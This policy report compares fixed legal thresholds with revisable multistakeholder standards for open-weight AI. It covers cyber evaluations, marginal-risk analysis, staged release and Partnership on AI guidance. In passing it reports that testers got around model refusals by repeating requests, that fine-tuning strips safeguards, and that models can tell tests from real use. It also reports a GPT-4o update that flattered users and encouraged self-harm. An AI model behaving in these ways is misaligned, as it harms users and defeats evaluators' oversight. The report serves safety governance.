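# Multistakeholder Processes and Iterative Standards for Open-Source AI Risks

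## Open-weight models, fixed limits and standards written by many parties

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to any input. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware and alter it. Open-weight language models now write software, work through long tasks as agents and, in tests, break into simulated corporate networks. One proposal for handling the risks is for developers, model-hosting websites, civil society groups, researchers and governments to write standards together and revise them as evidence comes in. The main alternative is a law that fixes a level of capability in advance and bars release or imposes new duties above it.

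### What an open release contains

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, but modifying a finished one costs far less. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, so that a law firm, for example, can adapt a general model to its own contracts. A fine-tuned model is called a derivative, as is a model made by merging the weights of several others. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, which are measures that make a model less able or less willing to help with harm.

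Most users get open models from a hosting platform. The central one is Hugging Face, which held more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). ModelScope plays a similar role in China, and Civitai is known for image models. Before a model reaches the final user, one company may also fine-tune it and another may build an application on it. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with industry, academia and civil society, calls this set of actors the "value chain". With a closed model, one company often fills most of these roles.

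People commonly call any downloadable model "open source". Strictly, the term also requires the code, information about the training data and a licence that meets a published definition, such as the one from the Open Source Initiative. Someone who has only the weights can run and modify a model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. Few prominent releases meet the strict definition. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the data recipe that the definition requires. However, a Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code of a national model, and Partnership on AI counts OLMo and Pythia, two models from research groups, as more open than Meta's Llama 3. The weights still matter most for risk, because they are what a person needs to repurpose a model.

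### What the developer gives up

The developer of a closed model controls the interface through which people use it, so it can watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

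Nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability a month later, it can delete its own files and ask hosting platforms to do the same, but the copies on other people's machines will still work, and their owners can pass them on, even after the developer releases a corrected version.

The developer also cannot monitor people who run the model on private hardware. Their requests never reach the developer, so it has no logs that could reveal a fraud campaign and no accounts to close.

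The remaining safeguards are those the developer trained into the weights, mainly a tendency to refuse harmful requests. These are weak, because anyone with the weights can often train that tendency away. AISI did not need to do this with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. When the model occasionally refused a hacking task, the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times. In a later test, reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI met no refusals. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through ordinary fine-tuning, and standard tests did not detect the change.

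Parties other than the developer retain some control further along the value chain. Partnership on AI notes that a hosting service that runs models for its customers can monitor their use much as an application builder can. A platform can also take down a derivative built for abuse. A rule addressed only to developers misses these powers, which is a large part of the case for including those other parties in the drafting.

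The permanence of a release also benefits users, because the provider cannot change or retire a model that a hospital or ministry runs on its own machines. Running the model locally also means that no data goes to the provider. AISI lists both among the benefits of open weights, along with safety research that requires access to the weights.

### Who makes the leading models, and how far they trail

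At the end of 2026 most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks the large ones by general capability in its *Vergleich großer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (>150B)*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, leads with 337 points, ahead of Tencent's Hy4 with 326 and Amazon's Ergo with 323. The top twelve entries come from nine Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba and Z.ai, and two American ones, Amazon and Thinking Machines. Europe's best-known open developer, the French company Mistral, sits lower. In the results Amazon (2026) published with Ergo on 1 December, Mistral Large 4 trailed Ergo on all three of the public benchmarks that compared them in detail.

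How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on what one measures. For cyberattack skills, policymakers most often cite AISI's estimate of four to seven months. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. It also tested each model on longer exercises, including a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI had previously measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

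AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it rests on few exercises, and thinks its setup slightly understated what the open models could do. Other measurements give similar gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compared Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models and found a gap at the upper end of the range. In December, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks. The gap has therefore stayed roughly the same since July, while the models that anyone can download have become more capable. None of these networks had human defenders, so the results are limited evidence about attacks on well-protected organisations.

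The lag looks shorter on general capability. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a public closed model had first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, when Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag rose because the measure grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, then drops. Mozilla puts the average lag at about four months. All these estimates use public releases, and closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

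The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's most capable closed models in 2027. The lag is also relevant to marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. It can also help judge whether rules are being written quickly enough, since a rule that takes two years to write will apply to models several generations newer than those its drafters had in mind.

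### Limits fixed in advance

A fixed capability limit can be based on a test of a model's abilities or on a proxy for them. Lawmakers have mostly chosen a proxy, the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A developer can estimate this number before training, and a regulator can check it without testing the model.

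The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties also apply to open models, though open-source models below the threshold are exempt from some documentation requirements. The Commission can amend the threshold and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

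In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above it had to tell the federal government about their training runs, their safety test results and how they protected their model weights. A separate threshold of 10²³ operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

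California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A fine-tuned derivative of such a model would have counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill came closer than the other two to barring release, because a developer could not have released a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

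A rule of thumb shows where a given model falls. Training takes about six operations per parameter (for this purpose, per weight) for each token, the word or piece of a word that a model reads as a unit. Two of the six go into making a prediction and four into working out how to correct the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

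6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is almost four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one. The model was therefore presumed to pose systemic risk under the EU law, but it would have fallen below the executive order's general threshold and outside SB 1047.

The calculation gives a different result for many newer models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, because the rule counts only that active fraction. Artificial Analysis lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 552 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active, and scores it just two points below Amazon's Ergo. A model with 16 billion active parameters would have to train on about 104 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, to cross the EU line. The rule leaves out some of the computation that developers use after the main training run, so the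 true total would be higher. Still, a 2026 model far more capable than Llama 3.1 could plausibly have used less computation in its main training run.

A limit based on measured ability would avoid that problem, but someone would have to choose the test and the passing mark. Suppose a law barred the open release of any model that could take over a simulated corporate network unaided. Martin reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small network in three of ten attempts, succeeded once on a harder version and never compromised the institute's most difficult network. Whether the law barred its release would depend on which network the law named and how many successes it required.

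### Standards written by many parties

In a multistakeholder process, companies, civil society, researchers, technical communities and sometimes governments draft rules together. Shared drafting distinguishes it from consultation, a weaker form of participation in which an agency invites comments and then writes the rule alone. Wide authorship does not by itself produce a standard. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio (2025), had contributions from 96 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, but it gathers evidence and recommends no specific policies.

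An iterative standard is published in successive versions, with a stated process for revising it as evidence or technology changes. Revisions might follow a calendar or a trigger, such as a new kind of attack. A promise to keep the document up to date is not enough, because nobody can tell when a revision is overdue.

Unlike both, a statute binds everyone within its jurisdiction, whether or not they helped to write it. It is also slower to change, because that usually takes another statute. Statutes and voluntary standards can work together. The EU, for example, attached a voluntary code of practice to its AI Act to help developers comply with the law's general duties.

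A company can change its own safety policy quickly, but the policy binds only that company, which also judges its own compliance. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta, which in 2025 released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. They add that one company can publish a model after minimal evaluation even if another considers it too dangerous to release openly. A shared standard is meant to prevent such differences, but it does so only among those who accept it.

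Formal standards bodies also draft with many parties and revise their standards. The best known is ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards institutes, one for each country. Committees of experts write the drafts and the national members vote on them. A standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, which is between five and nine times the cyber lag that AISI measured in July 2026. ISO then reviews it at least every five years. The processes proposed for open-weight models are lighter, because an organisation can convene them without national delegations and publish a new version in months. But they lack ISO's settled voting rules and much of its standing with governments and courts.

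A voluntary standard applies only to those who adopt it. This is a bigger limitation than usual for open-weight models, because a single capable developer outside the agreement can make a model available to everyone. Nine of the eleven companies at the top of the open-weight ranking are in China, while much of the drafting has taken place in Europe and the United States. Hosting platforms can partly overcome this limitation by adopting a standard and applying it to every model they distribute, including models whose developers never agreed to it, though users can still look for the same files elsewhere.

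## The argument for revisable standards and the argument for fixed limits

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, called for shared release standards and, in the same list of recommendations, for some models to stay closed. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others adapt to particular tasks.) The list has five items:

1. Developers and governments should accept that opening certain very capable models would be too dangerous, at least at first.
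2. Before opening a model, developers should assess its risks rigorously, including what others could turn it into by altering it.
3. Developers should consider alternatives that bring some of the same benefits at less risk, such as opening access in stages or giving researchers and auditors supervised access.
4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should together define fine-grained standards for when to release which components of a model.
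5. Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough.

The joint standards would cover individual components because developers can release a model's weights, code and training data separately. Seger and colleagues wanted researchers to work out what a person could do with each combination, so that a standard could restrict only the dangerous ones. They gave open-source communities a central role in the drafting, alongside technical experts, policymakers and civil society. No existing body was an obvious host for this work. ISO and the American standards agency NIST had published AI standards but did not seem to have dealt with open foundation models, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, mostly kept their best models closed.

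They doubted that a voluntary standard would be enough, because developers might ignore it or pick friendly assessors. The last item on the list therefore adds liability law, licensing and fines. They expected some future models to be too risky to open-source, though they did not claim this of any model in 2023. They also expected that some of these models could be opened later, once society had better defences. Their proposal combines a shared standard with a limit, and much of the later disagreement is about how firm that limit should be.

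### The argument in four premises

The argument for revisable standards combines the work of several authors and has four premises. First, training compute and benchmark scores are poor guides to harm. Second, a release decision should depend on the model's marginal risk. Third, that risk depends on defences and on many actors besides the developer, and it changes when they do. Fourth, no single group knows enough to judge it. If all this is true, a limit set in advance will soon be wrong, and the people with the relevant knowledge should revise it together from time to time.

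The evidence against simple proxies is good. Some of the clearest harm from open models has come from small ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that many prominent image generators run on an iPhone or a MacBook, and that people have used open image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. A compute threshold meant for the largest language models does not cover these models. Measured capability is a better guide than compute. However, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) calls a capability threshold a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule, because two equally capable models can call for different release policies if substitutes are easier to get for one of them, or if defenders can respond to it faster.

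Supporters of fixed limits concede most of this. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends using several criteria together. It also explains why companies still rely on capability, because estimating the likelihood of an attack would add more uncertainty. Imperfect proxies are a good reason not to base a release decision on a single number, but a weaker reason to have no limit at all.

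### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues built their framework to settle a recurring confusion. A researcher shows that an open language model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and a critic replies that the same information is on the internet. Both may be right, but only the comparison between them bears on the decision to release. The framework has six steps, to be repeated for each kind of misuse:

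1. **Threat identification.** Name the misuse, how it would work, who would attempt it and with what resources.
2. **Existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** Describe what already stops it, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Show what open models add to that risk and whether they get past those defences. If the comparison is with a closed model, check how well the closed model's safeguards work in practice.
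5. **Ease of defence.** Ask how defenders could adapt, including by using open models themselves.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the conclusion takes for granted.

The paper's authors judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had suitable tools long before language models, defenders could run the same tools first, and in early 2024 the authors knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully for this purpose. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images made without consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but a fine-tuned open model lets someone with no skill produce them of a particular person, and several incidents had already occurred. Since models that run on a laptop cannot be contained, the authors thought it more practical to act against models tailored to this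 use and against the spread of the images.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, though they say that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. Those six studies, on their own, had not shown that open models add risk, but the risk may still exist.

The 2024 judgment on cyber risk has held up poorly. It assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Since then, open models have completed attacks on simulated corporate networks, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as showing some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since AISI began testing. These results measure capability rather than marginal risk, because defenders gain from the same models, but they are enough to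 reopen the 2024 conclusion. This probably counts in favour of revisable standards, because the framework required the assumption to be written down, so a later reviewer can see which part has failed.

In January 2025, Bengio's international report described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged in marginal terms, but that consensus covers only the method. Kapoor and colleagues state that their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions. It does not weigh risks against benefits or account for the harm of withholding a model, and it cannot address dangers that nobody has thought of. Someone still has to set a limit on added risk, even if the drafters don't call it a limit.

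### Defences, other actors and scattered knowledge

The case of sexual images also supports the premise about other actors. Kapoor and colleagues write that to reduce that harm, model developers would have to coordinate with social media companies and hosting platforms such as Civitai.

Raman and colleagues suggest setting a firm limit earlier for biological and chemical weapons and taking a more adaptive approach to cyberattacks. A software company can patch a flaw fairly quickly, while new physical protection against a biological or chemical attack is slow and expensive. On this view, the choice between fixed limits and revisable standards can depend on how fast defenders can respond to each risk.

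Knowledge about AI risks is scattered among different groups. Özcan and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two expert reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies concentrated on specialised tools for designing proteins and related molecules, and took a fairly calm view. The research organisation RAND looked mainly at general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert level. Both agreed that an attacker would still need substantial expertise, but rules based on each report alone would have had different priorities. People who build products on top of models know of other problems, such as speech-to-text tools that have inserted imaginary treatments into patients' records.

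This is a strong argument for inviting many people to draft, but it doesn't show that the standard should be flexible. Raman and colleagues want many parties to set firm thresholds, and they sought input from many parties on their own drafts. The first draft, which followed a roundtable in November 2024, covered only malicious uses of a model's capabilities. After a virtual workshop and comments by email, the next version also covered harms such as large-scale discrimination.

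### Two attempts at agreement

In April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, brought together people from AI companies, universities and civil society for several days at Bellagio in Italy. The eighteen signatories, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, set out seven points of emerging consensus:

- Open and closed models both have legitimate roles and will coexist, though a small subset of models may need more restrictive release.
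- Openness is a spectrum, and publishing weights is only one part of it.
- Publishing weights tends to magnify both the good and the harm a model can do.
- Release decisions should weigh marginal risks and marginal benefits, with more testing for more capable models.
- There was no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model that it clearly should not have.
- Release decisions involve value judgments, so decision-makers should apply them consistently and explain them.
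- Open models are not the same thing as open-source software.

For the riskier subset, the group endorsed "precautionary friction", such as staged release or supervised access. It listed seventeen open questions, including what should trigger restrictions and how much risk to tolerate. The participants agreed that some limit exists but did not decide where it lies. Their finding that no major release had been a clear mistake was tentative, and it came well before the models of 2026.

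Mozilla and Columbia University hosted the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists took part after six weeks of preparation. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports the results. The participants held that safety depends at least as much on the whole system in which a model runs as on the model itself. They wanted interoperable safety tools that any developer could inspect, and a wider range of languages and cultures represented in deciding what counts as harm. They produced a research agenda, a map of the available tools and a plan for better content filters, which screen what goes into a model and what comes out. They also acknowledged that there were few safety tests for languages other than English or for models that handle images and sound, that defences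 for AI agents were weak, and that the communities most affected by AI harms had too little say.

Most of the people who reached this agreement already favoured openness. The series began with an open letter in 2023 that called openness "an antidote not a poison". The paper's listed affiliations include Meta, Mistral, Google DeepMind and Hugging Face, but no Chinese developer. Aviya Skowron of the research group EleutherAI co-wrote the marginal-risk paper and both convening papers, and Seger signed the Carnegie text, so the documents are less independent of each other than a reader might assume from their number.

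Relying on filters also has a technical limit. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone who holds the weights can switch external filters off. Filters can help a hospital or school prevent harmful outputs, but they do little to stop someone who wants to produce them.

### The case for firm limits

Özcan and colleagues would shift the burden of proof to developers. Under a marginal-risk test, a model can usually be released unless someone shows that it adds harm. They want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be controlled. They do not consider the absence of a catastrophe so far to be enough, because capabilities are rising quickly and the first clear evidence of danger might be the harm itself.

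Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access. Most models could stay fully open. A frontier model that crossed a defined safety threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank grants access to medical data. Others could experiment in a sandbox, where they could use a model without holding its weights. Some future models might never qualify for any open tier, which Özcan and colleagues accept as a natural consequence of taking the risks seriously.

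The paper illustrates the present disorder with two models from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of assisting with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks. General benchmarks do not measure knowledge of weapons, as the paper partly concedes, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. The paper's claim that nobody had a common test for comparing the two models is better supported.

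Raman and colleagues go further and hold that certain outcomes are intolerable whatever the benefits. They want to prevent these outcomes in advance, using thresholds that are "good, not perfect". They recommend extra caution for open weights. Where a company might set its limit for weapons knowledge at the level of a human expert, they suggest a limit about halfway to that level for a model intended for open release. They also argue that some thresholds should be based on what the model could do without safeguards, because safeguards are so weak.

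Raman and colleagues also address uncertainty in test results. In an invented example, the limit is a 20% improvement in how well novices plan an attack, and a trial finds a 12% improvement, with a plausible range from 2% to 22%. The model passes if the rule uses the average and fails if it uses the top of the range. Raman and colleagues let developers use either test, but say that someone should run a larger trial when the range includes the limit.

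Their scheme still lacks numbers where it most needs them. They ask for thresholds specific enough that different evaluators would reach the same verdict. Yet their limit for weapons is a model "substantially more useful" than sources such as scientific papers and manuals, and two of their sample thresholds for other risks have x% and y% in place of figures. They leave regulators to set those figures with industry, researchers and affected communities. A fixed limit therefore needs much the same drafting process as revisable standards. The two sides differ mainly over what to do while the evidence is incomplete.

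### Weights that are already out

The main objection to revisable standards is that a revision cannot change weights that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to the closed model GPT-4o made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI cannot do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If a committee learned of a serious flaw in the open model, it could revise its standard the next day, but the revision would affect only what developers do afterward.

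Learning from experience works well when mistakes are small or reversible. With open-source AI, the evidence that prompts a revision may be a harm that the previous standard allowed, and the model that caused it stays in circulation. This objection is much weaker for modest risks, where an error does little harm, and a flexible standard still looks sensible for those.

One reply is staged release. A developer first offers the model through its own servers or to selected testers, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights only if it finds nothing alarming. The standard can still change before then. Staged release provides information, though perhaps not about the worst users, since a patient attacker who expects the weights to come out has good reason to wait. Handing the weights to a limited group is riskier than offering access through a server. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's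 first LLaMA model, in March 2023, as proof that limits on who may hold the weights are hard to enforce. Casper and colleagues discuss technical alternatives, such as keeping some layers of a model on the developer's server or encrypting the model so that it runs only with the developer's help. None of these is ready, and current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading open models.

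The other reply is stricter testing before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers who cannot recall a model face considerable pressure to get this stage right. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that existing tests suit closed models, and they propose evaluation approaches designed for open ones. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family fulfilled their approaches 1 to 4, and most fulfilled none. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release against deliberate attempts to retrain it for harm.

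Better testing is a valid answer to the objection, though most developers have not tried it. Both sides can use it, since a revisable standard can require the test and a fixed limit can define which results are unacceptable.

### The moving baseline

Better testing does not solve another problem with marginal risk. Raman and colleagues warn that if evaluators compare each new model with those already available, total risk could grow exponentially while every release looks acceptable.

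Suppose that each open release adds 10% to the risk left by the one before it, and that reviewers judge 10% to be marginal. After eight releases the risk has grown by a factor of

1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1

The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured risk on such a scale. But 10% is not an absurd choice, since Raman and colleagues use a 10% gain on one dimension, such as accuracy, as an example of an increase that is detectable but less than significant.

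| Release | Increase over the previous release | Total risk (start = 1) | Total risk if defences cut it by 5% after each release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 10% | 1.46 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 10% | 1.61 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 10% | 2.14 | 1.42 |

A reviewer who allowed risk to rise at most 50% above the original starting point would stop at the fifth release, while one who compared each model only with the previous one would never stop. The last column shows that better defences slow the growth in risk, but they would have to cut risk by about 9% after every release to keep it from rising.

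An old baseline can lead a developer to withhold a model even when a rival's model with the same abilities is already on thousands of computers, and withholding it then makes nobody much safer. The marginal test correctly accounts for this, but it covers only a single developer's decision and gives no guidance on the combined effect of many developers' decisions. A standard could include one comparison with the tools available today and another with a fixed reference, such as what a person could do with a search engine and no AI model.

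It also matters whether the baseline model is open or closed. A provider can withdraw a closed model overnight, so its existence is a poor reason to release an equally capable open model, which cannot be withdrawn. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves the most intensive testing for open releases that exceed the closed frontier, a threshold that rises as closed models improve.

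### Limits that move by rule

A limit can also move according to a rule agreed in advance. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows this idea from banking. Under Basel III, the international rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, regulators can make banks hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast compared with the economy. When AI capabilities grow unusually fast, Mehta would make companies take more precautions, such as isolating a model from networks, restricting its tools, slowing deployment and commissioning independent audits.

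The first of his measures estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective compute used in training, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach. A and R each range from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. A second measure counts hours of expert testing and gives more credit to independent testers with deeper access. Under Mehta's illustrative weighting, 500 hours by fully independent testers who can only send prompts count as much as 100 hours by similar testers with full access to the model's weights. A third measure scores how consistently the model follows its safety rules under pressure.

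A Capability Surge Index then tracks how fast the total ECAR of the leading companies is rising, along with results from dangerous-capability tests and benchmarks. A public coordinator would have to respond to the index openly but could decide how much to tighten the controls. Mehta expects a moving limit to be harder to game than a fixed one, because companies can time a release to stay just below a fixed limit. Under his proposal, a single alarming test result could also tighten the controls immediately.

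The scheme covers models that companies use internally, and Mehta leaves external releases for a later phase. It would be harder to apply to open weights than to banking, because banks can rebuild their capital after regulators relax the rules in a calm period, while weights published in such a period remain available through the next surge. The formula also brings back the moving baseline, since A and R depend on the most advanced systems of the day and an unchanged model gets a lower score as its competitors advance. A version for open weights would need a fixed reference for both, and it could perhaps use the index to lengthen testing before release, the only stage at which the developer has control. Nobody has tried the scheme even for internal models, but it does specify in advance what will prompt a change, which a promise to revise a standard often leaves vague.

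### What a standard can require today

Any rule, fixed or revisable, can require only what developers know how to do. Casper and colleagues list sixteen unsolved technical problems in five areas: choosing training data, making models resist tampering, testing them under tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing them after release.

A standard could already require tests of what a model does after someone has altered it, because testing only the original version misses the main way open models differ from closed ones. But evaluators disagree about which alterations to try and how to measure the effort involved, and a loose requirement might reward developers for adding superficial protections that pass one particular test. Advanced models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which complicates further testing.

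Requiring a model to resist tampering would be premature. Researchers have tried many training methods to make dangerous knowledge hard to recover. Other teams that test these methods usually find them far weaker than first reported, and the stronger ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome.

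Tracing is more promising for hosting platforms. Researchers can now reconstruct something like a family tree of models from the weights alone, which could help platforms recognise derivatives that uploaders have not declared. Platforms still struggle to find and remove models that break their rules, partly because there are so many.

The best results so far come from leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues summarise experiments by O'Brien and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked on both papers. O'Brien's team filtered out text related to biological threats before training, using less than 1% of the computation that training required. The resulting models had much less knowledge of the subject and withstood far more retraining than models from which developers had tried to remove the knowledge after training. The filter also removed many harmless documents.

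The protection also has gaps. A filtered model could still answer dangerous questions when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer, which is a practical concern because models now routinely search the web. A different team found filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, so its success seems to depend heavily on the details of the method. An attacker with suitable data may also still be able to retrain a filtered model cheaply.

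Filtering appears to work for broad areas of science but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Whether it works for cybersecurity is unknown, because breaking into a system takes largely the same knowledge as protecting it. A standard could therefore call for developers to filter biological data and publish how much they removed and at what cost, which they often omit today. For hacking skills, it would have to rely on testing and staged access until someone shows that filtering can separate offensive from defensive knowledge.

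## The Partnership on AI's guidance for releasing models

In 2023 the Partnership on AI wrote guidance for developers who release foundation models, with separate advice for open weights, and promised to keep revising it. The guidance is voluntary. The Partnership is a non-profit that brings together companies, universities, civil society groups and media organisations. Its *Annual Report 2024* reports 128 partners in 16 countries.

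### From a draft to three checklists

The Partnership's steering committee on AI safety began discussing the idea in 2022, and formal drafting began with an IBM workshop in April 2023. A working group then met through the summer. Partnership on AI (2023) published the draft in London on 24 October, a week before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety. The public had until 15 January 2024 to comment, and the Partnership expected to publish an updated version that spring.

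The draft addressed only the organisations that train models. Commenters pointed out that responsibility extends to other parties as models become easier to obtain and adapt, according to Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The Partnership took up this criticism in the next stage of its work.

On 11 April 2024 the Partnership and GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, held a workshop on open models with 50 experts from industry, universities and civil society. A policy specialist from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that had just consulted the public on open weights, gave the opening remarks. According to Partnership on AI's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models*, the central question was how to reduce harm from open models "without hindering their accessibility". The Partnership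 also noted that research had not yet found open models to be significantly riskier than closed ones. The workshop's central question presupposed that capable models would stay open, which may help explain why the workshop produced many measures for managing open models but no rule for when to keep one closed.

The Partnership planned to publish the results before the next AI summit, in Seoul in May. It published them on 11 July as the report on the value chain, which divides 15 measures among developers and other parties. On 26 November, 13 months after the draft, the Partnership added three checklists, each for a different kind of release. The checklist for open models, part of Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, contains the July measures almost word for word.

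### How a developer uses the guidance

A developer answers two main questions on the guidance website. The first is about the model, which belongs to one of three types:

- **Specialised narrow purpose:** a model for one well-defined task with little potential for harm, such as generating music.
- **Advanced narrow and general purpose:** a general model such as a chatbot, or a narrower one that can produce convincing fake media or assist an attack.
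- **Paradigm-shifting or frontier:** a general model that is significantly more capable than the current state of the art.

A developer whose model does not fit one type should choose the more capable type. The second question is how the model will be released, and there are four options. "Open access" means publishing at least the weights. "Restricted" access lets people use the model only through an interface that controls what they can do with it. "Closed development" limits access to the organisation and a few outside testers. A "research release" shares an experimental model that would need much more work before commercial use. Developers who significantly expand an existing model should go through the process again.

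The website then displays the guidelines for that combination. Partnership on AI listed 22 possible guidelines in the 2023 draft, including testing by outside researchers, incident reporting, fair pay for data workers, and disclosure of environmental impacts. Most guidelines have baseline practices, which are the suggested minimum, and recommended practices that go further.

These two levels let the Partnership ask more of the developers of riskier models. For example, a developer should try to defeat a model's own safeguards before release, perhaps by fine-tuning the model against them. This is a baseline practice for advanced open models but only a recommended one for specialised open models.

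The Partnership on AI intends the guidelines to become more extensive as models become more capable and more widely available. A specialised open model gets 10 guidelines, an advanced open model gets 19, and a frontier model with restricted access gets all 22. A frontier model with open weights gets none, although by the same logic it should get at least 22.

### Fifteen measures for four groups

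The July 2024 report sorts its measures by whether they prevent harm, detect it or respond to it. Partnership on AI assigns primary responsibility for each one as follows:

| Purpose | Measure | Primary responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Source and filter training data responsibly | Developers |
| Prevent | Test for safety and misuse, internally and externally | Developers |
| Prevent | Disclose AI-generated content, for example with watermarks | Developers, application builders |
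| Prevent | Give later users guidance and safety tools | Developers |
| Prevent | Publish a responsible AI licence | Developers |
| Prevent | Moderate hosted models | Hosting platforms |
| Prevent | Add safeguards for particular uses | Adapters, application builders |
| Prevent | Release in stages | Developers |
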